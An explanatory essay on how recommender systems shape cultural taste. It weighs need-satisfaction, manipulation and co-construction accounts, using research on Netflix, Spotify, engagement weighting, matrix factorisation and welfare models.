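# How recommender systems shape cultural taste: satisfying needs, manipulating users, or building tastes together with them

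## The three accounts and the terms they rest on

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user from a large catalogue. Recommender systems fill the home pages of Netflix and Spotify and the lists of related books on Amazon. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues report in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) that Netflix's American catalogue holds about 7,000 films and series. Nobody looks through 7,000 titles, so the order in which they appear has a considerable effect on what people watch.

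The effect of this on cultural taste is disputed. The need-satisfaction account is that recommenders mainly find and serve tastes and needs that users already have. The manipulation account is that recommenders wrongly steer users' tastes towards ends that are not the users' own. The co-construction account is that users, designers and algorithms form tastes jointly, each adapting to the others.

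A hypothetical listener played no ambient music three years ago. Her streaming service kept suggesting this slow, mostly beatless style, which people often put on to work or sleep, and now she plays it every day. Her listening history fits all three accounts. A defender of need-satisfaction would say that she had always wanted something like it, perhaps to help her concentrate, and that the service spared her the search. A critic who suspects manipulation would say that the company benefits when a subscriber plays music all day that costs the company little, and that three years of pressure produced her liking for it. On the co-construction account, her skips and saves changed the suggestions while the suggestions changed what she listened for, and it is a mistake to look for the side that started it.

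### Exposure, engagement and taste

Exposure happens when a system puts an item in front of a user, whether or not she plays it. Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, plays, watch time, likes and returns to the service. The two can differ widely. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news service, found that the articles readers clicked covered a much narrower range of categories than the articles they saw, with an entropy of 0.540 against 0.835 (a higher figure means a wider spread).

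Taste is a fairly stable pattern in what a person likes and seeks out in music, film, books and similar works, including the standards she uses to judge them. Sociologists would add a good deal about social class and the company people keep, but even on this thin definition, taste involves more than engagement. Someone could play ambient music eight hours a day and neither know nor care whether a given record is good. Liz Pelly, a music journalist who has covered Spotify for years, made the same distinction in an interview with KQED when she separated music that listeners like from music that they are statistically unlikely to skip.

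### Four things a "want" can be

Recommenders mostly rely on revealed preferences, the economists' term for wants shown in behaviour. Stated preferences are what users say they want when asked. *Compass* (2026), a study of social media feeds, notes that the two can diverge because cognitive biases affect behaviour. But they also overlap, and in the news audit 77 per cent of 698 users had listed their most-clicked category among their stated preferences, though the lists missed much of the variety in what they clicked.

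A want endorsed on reflection is one that a person is glad to have. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) describes this using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "second-order desire", which means a desire about which desires to have. In Brown's example, a user scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos and want more, or the video may have caught her eye although she thinks the whole genre is a waste of time. She may have watched it out of hatred, or not watched it at all because her spouse was talking to her. A system that uses only the twelve seconds cannot distinguish these cases.

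*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the gap between what users consume and what they want. For example, a well-meaning host refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest emptied it, although the guest didn't want more. In the model, an impulsive "system 1" carries the user on to the next item with probability *p*, whatever her reflective "system 2" would prefer. A user who has already had enough therefore consumes an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) further items, which is one if *p* is 0.5 and nine if *p* is 0.9. The platform in this model aims only to improve the user's welfare, but it still goes wrong because it interprets the extra items as enjoyment.

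A need is a purpose that listening or watching serves, such as getting to sleep, and many works could serve it equally well. In *The Ghosts in the Machine*, Pelly (2025) cites a source close to Spotify who said internal research showed that many users came for a soundtrack to studying or dinner rather than for particular artists. A service can meet that need with music the listener has no taste for, so the claim that it gives people what they need is easier to defend than the claim that it gives them what they like.

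### The accounts at their strongest

The best numbers for the need-satisfaction account come from Netflix. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of them Netflix employees at the time, modelled the choices of two million users. They compared the chance that a user watches a title the system recommended to her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. Selection accounted for 51.3 per cent of the difference, meaning that the system picked users who were already more likely to watch the title. Targeting accounted for another 41.9 per cent, meaning that the recommendation made more difference to these users than it would have made to others. Simply being shown the title accounted for the remaining 6.8 per cent. If recommenders worked by pushing things at people, that last figure would probably be larger. But the researchers measured viewing, and they make no precise claim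 about how much it benefits anyone. Their model also doesn't establish where the users' preferences came from.

On the other side, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that recommenders can have an incentive to change what users want. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because people who hold them respond more strongly. A long-horizon recommender, which chooses content to maximize total response over many future interactions, can therefore score better by moving a user towards those preferences than by serving the ones she has. The argument's strength is that no engineer has to intend this. However, its evidence comes from simulated users in an environment built so that shifting preferences would raise the recommender's score. Carroll and colleagues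 say that nobody had yet measured how much of this happens in practice.

In Pelly's version, the company acts deliberately. Drawing on internal records and former employees' accounts, she describes a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content, which placed commissioned tracks with better profit margins on mood playlists. By 2023, more than 150 playlists, including "Ambient Relaxation" and "Deep Sleep", consisted almost entirely of such tracks. Spotify denies that it is trying to increase their share of streams or that it encouraged editors to add them. Pelly documents human editors replacing one ambient track with another for people who had already put the playlist on. Her reporting does not establish whether anyone came to like ambient music as a result.

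The standard example of co-construction is *The Mutual Domestication of Users and Algorithmic Recommendations on Netflix*, by Siles, Espinoza-Rojas and colleagues (2019). They interviewed 25 heavy Netflix users in Costa Rica with each person's account projected on a screen. Participants guarded their profiles. One 26-year-old woman told her sister, who had been watching soap operas on her profile, to stop "polluting" it and get her own account. Participants also weighed Netflix's suggestions against friends' opinions and published reviews. Taylor Annabell and Rasmussen (2026), in *An algorithmic event*, found a similar back-and-forth in five workshops with university students about Spotify Wrapped, the service's yearly summary of each user's listening. The students enjoyed this portrait of themselves and also criticized it. Both groups are probably more reflective than most users; the Costa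 Ricans were mainly educated people who had volunteered as heavy users.

A person can hold two or all three of these accounts, because they partly address different questions. Need-satisfaction concerns whether the result suits the user, manipulation concerns whether the influence was wrongful (one common criterion is hidden influence that exploits a weakness), and co-construction concerns how the taste came about. The ambient listener may have had a real need for quiet, developed her own taste within the genre by skipping and saving tracks, and still have been the target of a scheme to lower royalty payments. A jointly formed taste can still be the product of manipulation, just as a confidence trick needs the victim's cooperation. Siles and colleagues stress what users do, but they also describe a platform working to "colonize" its users and turn them into ideal consumers.

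### Why the log cannot decide

The listener's logged play of an ambient track may reflect an old taste, if she already liked such music and would have looked it up. It may reflect availability, if the track was there and she would have played something else as readily. Or she may have tried the music and learned that she likes it, with the underlying liking unchanged, which is preference discovery. The remaining possibility is a preference shift, where the suggestions changed what she wants.

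Discovery and shift are the hardest pair to separate, and the mathematics shows why. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, write the pleasure from a bundle of goods **x** at time *t* as

*u*ₜ = α + **x**ₜ′**β** + εₜ

where α is a known starting level, **β** lists how much the consumer really likes each good, and ε is noise. **β** never changes. The consumer does not know it, however, and carries an estimate that she revises after each experience, as a statistician would by fitting a regression. Carroll and colleagues instead let the preferences themselves move over time in response to what the recommender shows. Either model can produce a rising curve of ambient plays.

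According to Della Lena and colleagues, what a consumer can learn about her tastes depends on how someone has arranged her experiences, which is a reason not to count discovery as support for the need-satisfaction account. If the listener only ever hears ambient music during quiet mornings of work, she learns the combined value of the music and the mornings but cannot tell how much the music contributes. A provider who controls the combinations can sustain a mistaken estimate for a long time without changing her underlying liking. The same model can also produce the inconsistent judgements that psychologists often take as a sign that people construct their preferences on the spot, so inconsistency in the record does not prove that the underlying liking has changed.

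Some plays in the log are not the user's. Spotify now has a switch that keeps children's and family music out of a parent's recommendations, as Greenbaum reports in *Parents Have Been Waiting Years For This New Spotify Setting* (2026). Sometimes the log changes because the system has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, tracked a platform after a temporary campaign had ended. In two groups of users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, its share of recommendations was 1.13 and 1.71 per cent higher, in relative terms, than for comparable untreated users. The treatment made almost no difference among users who had already seen the most. The study attributes the increase to exploration forced by the campaign, from which the recommender learned more about these users. It argues that habit would have repeated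 their old viewing patterns. From the log alone, one might have concluded that the users' tastes had changed.

Experiments give better evidence than logs, but they are imperfect. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, point out that researchers can never fully isolate a control group, because its members are influenced by the choices of people who got the recommendations. In music, this influence can spread between friends.

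### The baseline problem

Saying that a recommender changed someone's taste means comparing her taste with what it would have been with no recommender or a different one. That alternative situation is the baseline, and nobody observes it. Friends, radio, critics and getting older also change people's tastes. According to *How Do Music Listening Habits Change With Age?* (Parris, 2026), musical taste largely forms in adolescence, and openness to new music declines after the mid-twenties. If that is right, a new daily habit is weaker evidence of outside influence in a 19-year-old listener than in a 45-year-old.

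The estimated effect of a recommender depends heavily on what it is compared with. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that Netflix would lose 16 per cent of its engagement if it replaced its current recommender with random recommendations, 12 per cent if it recommended whatever is popular, and only 4 per cent if it went back to the kind of algorithm it used a decade earlier.

Counting clicks on recommendations doesn't show what people would have done without them. If a shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat, the recommender gets the credit, although someone buying winter clothes might well have searched for a hat anyway. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) looked for products that had a sudden burst of visitors while direct traffic to the items recommended beside them stayed flat.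 Any extra visits to those items then had to come through the recommendation. From more than 4,000 such products, they concluded that at least 75 per cent of recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. Netflix has long said that 75 per cent of viewing comes from "some sort of recommendation", but that figure doesn't measure what people would have watched otherwise.

Choosing a baseline is even harder for tastes than for clicks. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a user with a version of herself who could survey all content and had full control over how her preferences developed. Since no such person exists, they use a recommender that picks at random. In their simulation, preferences drifted even under random recommendations, and in the opposite direction from where the engagement-seeking systems pushed them. Measuring change from users' initial preferences would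 therefore have given a wrong estimate of those systems' influence.

### Five tests

No single observation distinguishes the three accounts, but some observations are hard to explain under one of them. The table shows what we would expect of the ambient listener under each account.

| Test | Need-satisfaction | Manipulation | Co-construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do choices revert when recommendations change? | Little: she searches for ambient music herself, or meets the same need another way | Yes if the service only steered her choices; no if it altered her taste | In part, depending on what she has saved and made a habit of |
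| Does the new taste persist off the platform? | Yes | Only if the taste itself changed | Yes, where it has entered her routines and friendships |
| Does the change serve the platform's goal? | Often, because satisfied users stay | Yes, even where she gains nothing | Sometimes: the goal is one pressure among several |
| Would she endorse it once told how it came about? | Yes | No | It varies, and having had a hand in it helps |
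| Does her deliberate behaviour change the system? | Yes, and its picture of her improves | Only within limits that protect the platform's goal | Yes, and the changed system then acts on her |

Reversion is a good sign that a change in listening came from mere availability. Persistence is less useful than it seems, because the effects of a successful manipulation would also last. The platform's goal is most informative when its interests conflict with the listener's, since a company also profits from contented customers. The cheap ambient tracks may be an example. One of Pelly's sources summed up the attitude of those behind the programme as "if the user doesn't notice, then it's fine".

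Endorsement comes closest to what people care about, and it counts against a blanket rule that recommenders must leave preferences alone. Ashton and Franklin (2022) observe in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that users often consent to changes to their preferences. Someone who asks a service to teach her to like jazz, for example, wants her taste to change. But once she has the new taste, she may approve of how she acquired it because she has it, so it would be better to ask her before the change.

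Of these, outsiders can most easily check whether deliberate behaviour changes the system. Spotify's Taste Profile lets some paying subscribers describe in words what they want to hear next, as Hypebot reported in *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026), and one could compare the suggestions before and after. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), a study of Amazon's book recommendations, uses a measure from earlier work called Barrier-to-Exit, which is how much effort a user must make to show that her preferences within a category have changed. For the ambient listener, that would be the number of skips and searches she must make, once she tires of the music, before the service stops suggesting it.

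## How a recommender infers taste from behaviour

Because a recommender cannot observe what people like, it uses records of their past behaviour to predict what each user will do when a particular item appears. Companies keep some details of their systems secret, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that outsiders can still understand what these algorithms are trained to do and what data they use.

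### From the catalogue to the screen

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) uses company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents to piece together the usual design, a pipeline of four stages. Moderation removes items that break the law or the platform's rules. Candidate generation narrows the remaining items, which can number in the millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. Ranking gives each of those a score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order to improve the list as a whole. For example, Instagram's Explore page penalizes successive posts from the same account. Platforms can also use this stage to counter popularity bias, the tendency to over-recommend items that are already popular.

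Candidate generation discards far more items than ranking does, though most arguments about recommenders concern ranking. It must process a huge number of items quickly, so it often uses a smaller, less accurate version of the ranking model. If the small model scores an obscure record too low, the large one never scores it, however much the user would have liked it.

### Turning plays into a taste

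Modern recommenders grew out of collaborative filtering, a technique from the 1990s that looks for patterns across users. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) sums up the idea as "people who liked this also liked that". If many people who play one album also play another, the system can suggest the second to anyone who has played only the first, without needing any information about the music itself.

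Matrix factorisation, which became popular through a Netflix competition launched in 2006, infers taste from a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Almost all the cells are blank because nobody has tried more than a small fraction of the catalogue. The method gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, called a vector. To fill in a blank cell, it multiplies the user's vector by the item's vector entry by entry and adds up the results.

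Take the ambient listener as she was three years ago, and suppose that two numbers are enough to describe her. Her vector is (0.8, 0.2). A dance track has the vector (1, 0), an ambient track has (0, 1), and a track that mixes the two styles has (0.5, 0.5). Her scores are:

- Dance: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- Mixed: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5
- Ambient: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

The recommender therefore ranks the dance track first. Real systems use many more numbers and find them by trial and error, adjusting the vectors to reduce the squared differences between predicted and recorded responses.

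Suppose a playlist includes the ambient track anyway, and she plays it to the end, which the system records as a 1. The prediction was 0.2, so the error is 0.8. A simple training step multiplies the item's vector by a fraction of the error, say a tenth, and adds the result to the user's vector. Hers becomes (0.8, 0.28), and the ambient track now scores 0.28. If nothing else changes, it overtakes the dance track after fourteen full plays. In practice the track's own vector moves too, so her plays slightly alter what other people see. The calculation is the same whether she discovered a liking she always had, acquired a new one, or fell asleep with the music on.

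The labels "dance" and "ambient" are there to make the example easier to follow. In a real system, nobody labels the numbers. In 2018, as Brown recounts, Black users of Netflix noticed that the films it recommended to them often featured several Black characters. Netflix replied that it does not ask users their race. The pattern had apparently emerged from viewing histories, but users could not find out which similarities had produced it.

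Basic matrix factorisation also ignores order. If the listener plays dance music on the way to work and ambient music at her desk, her vector blends the two. A sequence model predicts the next entry in her ordered history, much as a language model predicts the next word, so it can suggest different music for her commute and her desk. Some recommenders of 2025 and 2026 borrow more from language models. They give each item a short string of codes based on its sound, images or description, and recommend an item by generating its codes. This can merge candidate generation and ranking into one step, and it helps with new releases, which have codes before anyone has played them. Others start from a general language model, which has already processed a lot of writing about films and records and can take a written request into account. But the data used to train these recommenders still consist largely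 of logged behaviour.

### How one weight changes the winner

A platform may want to entertain its users, but as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, a goal that broad is no help in deciding which item to show someone next. Platforms therefore predict several specific responses and add them up. Thorburn and his co-authors illustrate this with a formula, which Brown reproduces:

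Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr means probability, and dwell time is how long the user spends on the item, measured here in minutes. Suppose the recommender is choosing between a concert clip and a prank video for the top place, and the penalties are zero for both.

| Video | Pr(like) | Pr(comment) | Pr(share) | Dwell time | Value if shares count 10 | Value if shares count 15 |
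|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert clip | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2.65 | 2.75 |
| Prank video | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 2.50 | 2.90 |

The concert ranks above the prank with the original weights. Raising the weight on shares above 12.5 reverses the order, even though the user and every prediction about her stay the same.

According to Thorburn and colleagues, some companies tune the weights to improve a broader measure such as retention, which is whether users keep coming back. Companies also revise the weights when the interface changes. For example, a bigger like button attracts more likes, so each one means less. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with experts from seven large platforms. It gives the example of YouTube, which in 2012 stopped maximizing clicks alone and began to count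 watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

Some systems use a neural network instead of a fixed formula, but somebody still has to decide what counts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) explains that the platform first assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour, and the network learns from those values.

### What the signals leave out

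Viewing time alone is weak evidence of taste, as Brown's example of the twelve-second stop showed. Other signals are better evidence, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests relying more on those that take effort and thought, such as survey answers, than on idle scrolling. Even these can mislead, since a long comment may be a rant and a purchase may be an impulse. A sincere "like" can also be ambiguous. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a photograph of a singer at the Grammys may like the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

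The meaning of a signal also depends on the design of the app. On the Chinese short-video platform studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, each video fills the screen, starts automatically and replays until the user scrolls on. A video left playing on an unattended phone could therefore be mistaken for one the user likes, unless the company filters out such cases. But a quick skip on this platform is fairly good evidence that the user isn't interested, because they have at least glanced at the video, whereas an Amazon shopper who doesn't click on a suggestion may never have noticed it.

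A recommender that gives heavy weight to an ambiguous signal can misjudge what users value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the stated values of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, with the values expressed in their feeds. The values in posts from accounts they followed matched their own moderately well (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with their own (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched users' values much better than replies, which people often write to argue. Yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replies caused the mismatch, and replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement they recorded. Music and film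 probably provoke less hostile engagement than politics, though people do hate-watch television.

### When more engagement means less welfare

The two-self model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an impulsive "system 1" keeps the user going after her reflective "system 2" has had enough, shows how far engagement and welfare can separate. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Her interest survives each item with probability *q*, so she wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. System 1 then adds *p*/(1 − *p*) more, which cost her *W* each and give her nothing. If she uses the platform at all, her expected session length *T* and welfare *S* are

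*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it stays away if *S* would be negative.

Let *v* be 2, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.8, so that she wants five items. If system 1 never interferes (*p* = 0), she watches five and her welfare is 5. If the platform then finds content that is harder to stop watching and *p* rises to 0.8, she watches nine and her welfare falls to 1. When *p* reaches five-sixths, she watches ten and her welfare is zero. Above that she quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". A company that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until she left.

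The company could also have reached the same session length, nine items, by offering better material. If *p* stays at zero and *q* rises to eight-ninths, she watches nine items and her welfare is 9.

Compelling content can be good for the user. Suppose an item's value rises with its pull, so that *v* equals 2 + *p*. Welfare then peaks when *p* is about 0.55 and she watches about six items. Engagement doesn't peak until *p* is about 0.9, when she watches between fourteen and fifteen items and her welfare has dropped to zero. Increasing pull therefore serves both the platform and the user up to a point, but the session data don't show where that point is.

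Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that a recommender satisfies users' needs. Regret doesn't prove manipulation either, because in this model people can regret using a feed even though the platform means well and nobody's tastes change. The model's most disputable assumption is that the reflective self is always right about what is good for the user. In matters of taste, its preferences may reflect snobbery more than the impulsive self's do.

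### Asking people what they want to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether people want what engagement ranking gives them. The experiment concerns social media posts, so it is only indirect evidence about films or music. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

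Users liked the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the posts in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread). They liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations, and its posts expressed more anger, by 0.47. Despite this small overall preference, the algorithm had a large effect on use. In a long-running Twitter trial that Cunningham and colleagues cite, users with a chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day.

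Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant by picking, from the same twenty or so posts, the ten that scored best on the participant's own answers. This feed contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, mostly because it had fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want can therefore narrow what they see, which would matter for music too if listeners mostly asked for what they already knew. The test was limited, since engagement ranking had chosen about half of the available posts and nobody used the new feed for any length of time.

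### Surveys, ratings and retention

Few critics want platforms to discard engagement data. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), in which young American adults designed news feeds for imagined people, treats stated preferences as a complement to engagement, as do Milli and colleagues. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used surveys about individual items in some form. One advantage of surveys is that platforms can send them to a random sample of users, whereas most engagement comes from a small minority.

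But most users never answer a survey about most items, so the platform has to predict what they would have said. One company reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the variation. The wording of a survey also affects its results. People seldom give anything below a four on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey offered four degrees of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding", and only one option for disapproval. Timing matters as well, because a survey taken straight after someone first hears a record will miss that they would have come to love it by the fifth listen.

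Ratings have a different problem, which *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) illustrates with a story about one of its authors. The author's first DVD order from Netflix was "Lawrence of Arabia", which runs for nearly four hours. The author returned it unwatched four months later and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

In their model, each work has lasting value, called enrichment, and immediate appeal, called temptation. People give more weight to enrichment when they rate a work than when they choose one. Suppose an epic scores 9 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, while a light comedy scores 5 and 7. If enrichment makes up a quarter of the choice score and temptation the rest, the comedy beats the epic by 6.5 to 3.75. If enrichment makes up three-quarters of the rating, the epic beats the comedy by 7.25 to 5.5. A recommender that relied on ratings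 would therefore suggest the epic. But if the viewer's alternative is her phone, with a choice score of 5 and an enrichment of 2, she will pick up the phone instead. Suggesting the comedy would have done her more good, because she would have chosen it over the phone and it has more enrichment.

Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knew all these quantities should always recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user does something else. In a test using MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings, this method beat recommendations based on ratings or clicks. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people were choosing between, so the researchers simulated those choices with their own model. The test therefore shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

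Retention is an attractive measure because it doesn't depend on what people say about themselves and companies already care about it. It can also correct mistakes companies make when they rely on short tests. They usually decide whether to launch a change after a one- or two-week experiment. When Facebook removed some quality controls from its ranking formula for a random group of users, those users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to run such comparisons for at least twelve months.

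Retention is hard to use for choosing the next song. Stray and colleagues note that subscription services depend on keeping their customers, but current recommenders struggle with long-term outcomes. Someone who cancels in June has responded to months of recommendations, the price, and whatever else was going on in her life. Estimating the right weights by experiment takes many large, long trials, while estimates from ordinary records mix up the effect of the recommendations with differences between users.

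Even perfect data on retention would not show how much users gain. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user comes back as long as her welfare is above zero, so the viewer who gains 1 from her nine items returns just as reliably as the viewer who gains 9.

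## How well recommendations serve the tastes people already have

A recommender can make someone better off without changing her tastes, by finding a film she would enjoy but would otherwise have missed. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them closely. Twenty titles are less than 0.3 per cent of the 7,000 in Netflix's American catalogue. If 50 of those 7,000 would suit a viewer tonight and she looked at 20 at random, she would have about a 13 per cent chance of seeing at least one that suited her.

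A recommendation can also tell a viewer something about a film. People can't be sure they will like a film until they watch it, and a system with data on how similar viewers responded can make a better guess than they could from the poster. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tested this on MovieLens, a non-commercial film site. They randomly chose which films to recommend to each user and asked users what they expected of films they hadn't seen. Recommendations increased viewing by more than exposure alone could explain. They also changed users' beliefs about the films and made users less uncertain, and those beliefs helped explain what users went on to watch. A recommendation can therefore change what a viewer watches by telling her more about the film, without changing her taste.

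### Two older ideas behind the account

Consumer sovereignty is the economic idea that consumers are the best judges of their own welfare, and that their demand should decide what producers make. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked at Netflix, apply a version of this idea to the company. Its revenue came entirely from monthly fees and members could cancel at any time, so the two consider maximizing revenue "fairly equivalent" to maximizing the value members get. Netflix therefore tested a new algorithm for two to six months, measuring how much people streamed and how many canceled.

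Customers are sovereign only in a limited sense, because the company trusts what they do over what they ask for. According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, customers ask for as much choice as possible, but a few well-chosen suggestions work better. The intuitions of the company's own staff were no more reliable. One list of titles similar to "House of Cards" looked more relevant and included the original version of the series, but it did worse in testing than a list that leaned towards popular titles.

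Paying a monthly fee is also a crude measure of satisfaction with recommendations, because a household can find the whole service worth the price but most of the recommendations poor. Netflix has since added a cheaper plan with advertising, so its revenue depends even less directly on what members think of the service.

The other idea comes from uses-and-gratifications research, a tradition in communication studies that dates back to work on radio audiences in the 1940s and examines what people use media for. Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch reviewed several lists of these uses in *Uses and Gratifications Research*. The longest includes diversion from routine, emotional release, companionship, personal identity and the reinforcement of values. According to a related theory, mood management, people often choose entertainment to change or prolong how they feel.

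People can watch the same sitcom for different reasons. One person lives alone and leaves it on for company, another watches it because everyone at work quotes it, and a third uses it to calm down after an argument. They share a taste in the sense that they play the same thing, but they would need different replacements if the sitcom disappeared. Netflix deals with this mainly by offering variety. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe a homepage of about 40 rows, with enough range that a member can skip whatever suits a different mood or another person in the household.

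Uses-and-gratifications research offers a richer picture of the needs a recommendation might satisfy, but it fits awkwardly with the need-satisfaction account. According to Montgomery College's *Uses and Gratifications Theory*, researchers in this tradition assume that people know their own motives well enough to report them, or at least to recognize them when a researcher describes them. Most recommenders never ask users about their motives. The researchers also set aside judgements about cultural value, so they can find that a programme relaxed its viewers without asking whether it was any good. Needs also don't come only from within, since Katz and colleagues discuss social conditions that can produce them, such as tension and conflict.

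### Separating taste from recommendation at Netflix

Netflix recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers. When one of them watches a thriller, it is hard to know how much credit the recommendation deserves. Zielnicki and colleagues tackle this with a model in which, each day, a user either picks one title or does something other than watch Netflix. The appeal of a title to her is

appeal = **a** · **b** + β + ε

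Here **a** and **b** are the user's and the title's vectors, as in matrix factorisation, except that the model works out **a** from the sequence of titles she has watched. β is a bonus that a title receives only if Netflix recommends it to her. The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears: in the large banner at the top, among the 25 most prominent places or among the top 100. ε is a random term.

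If *v* is a title's appeal before chance comes in, the probability that she picks it is

Pr(title) = *e*ᵛ / (1 + the sum of *e*ᵛ over all titles)

where the 1 stands for not watching. Suppose there are only two titles, a documentary and a comedy, and *e*ᵛ is 1 for both. She is then equally likely to watch the documentary, watch the comedy or do something else. If Netflix recommends the documentary and the bonus doubles its *e*ᵛ to 2, its probability rises from a third to a half, while the other two fall to a quarter each. Half of the documentary's gain comes at the expense of the comedy. The other half comes from evenings when she would not have watched anything.

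To estimate the bonus, Zielnicki and colleagues needed similar people who had seen different recommendations. Netflix has such users because it deliberately adds a little randomness to its recommendations to learn from the responses. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users in February and March 2025. They assumed that, among users the recommender represented similarly, the remaining differences in what it showed them were unrelated to their tastes.

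They then checked the model against a randomised experiment. For five weeks, eight groups of about a million users each saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from outside it. When a title became less visible and lost viewers, the researchers measured how many of those viewers moved to each other title and how many stopped watching that day. The model's predictions correlated with the measured shifts at 0.86 and explained 73 per cent of the variation.

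This is good evidence that the model handles modest changes to the homepage. Simpler recommenders would change it much more, and the researchers estimated the resulting losses of engagement by simulating homepages that no group in the experiment saw. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. The 4 per cent loss with matrix factorisation may be too high, because the researchers used a basic, untuned version of the method. But the simulation leaves out the trust that users would lose after weeks of bad suggestions, so Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low.

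Even if Netflix recommended programmes at random, 84 per cent of the engagement would remain. People could still search, and they would still have the row of programmes they had already started. A lot of the demand for Netflix evidently doesn't depend on how well it recommends.

But what people watch can change more than how often they watch. On a standard index, viewing would be 37.5 per cent more concentrated on a few titles with matrix factorisation, and 42.5 per cent more with a popularity list. Many users would still find something to watch, but more of them would choose the same titles. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that targeting helps moderately popular titles most. Hits need little help, and the most obscure titles may have too few potential viewers for the system to find. Aridor, who worked on both this study and the MovieLens experiment, says in Kellogg Insight's *What Lures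 Netflix Viewers?* (2026) that a company can have such a deep catalogue only if it can match titles to viewers efficiently.

### Selection, exposure and targeting

To illustrate how the researchers calculate the shares for selection, exposure and targeting, the table gives the number of people who watch a made-up film on a given day.

| | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
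| 10,000 average users | 10 | 18 |
| 10,000 users whom Netflix would choose | 70 | 126 |

The gap to explain, between the chosen users with a recommendation and average users without one, is 126 − 10 = 116 viewers.

- Selection is 70 − 10 = 60 viewers, or 52 per cent of the gap. These users were likelier to watch the film anyway.
- Exposure is 18 − 10 = 8 viewers, or 7 per cent. This is what the recommendation would add among average users.
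- Targeting is the remaining 48 viewers, or 41 per cent. The recommendation adds 56 viewers among the chosen users, which is 48 more than it would add among average ones.

These shares are close to the real averages of 51.3, 6.8 and 41.9 per cent. (The real effect on average users is larger than in the table: a recommendation roughly triples their chance of watching, though from a very low level.)

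Recommendations influence more people than the 6.8 per cent might suggest. In the table, 56 of the 126 viewers watch only because Netflix recommended the film. In the study, exposure and targeting together make up 48.7 per cent of the gap, and that whole share would disappear if Netflix stopped recommending the title to the users it had chosen.

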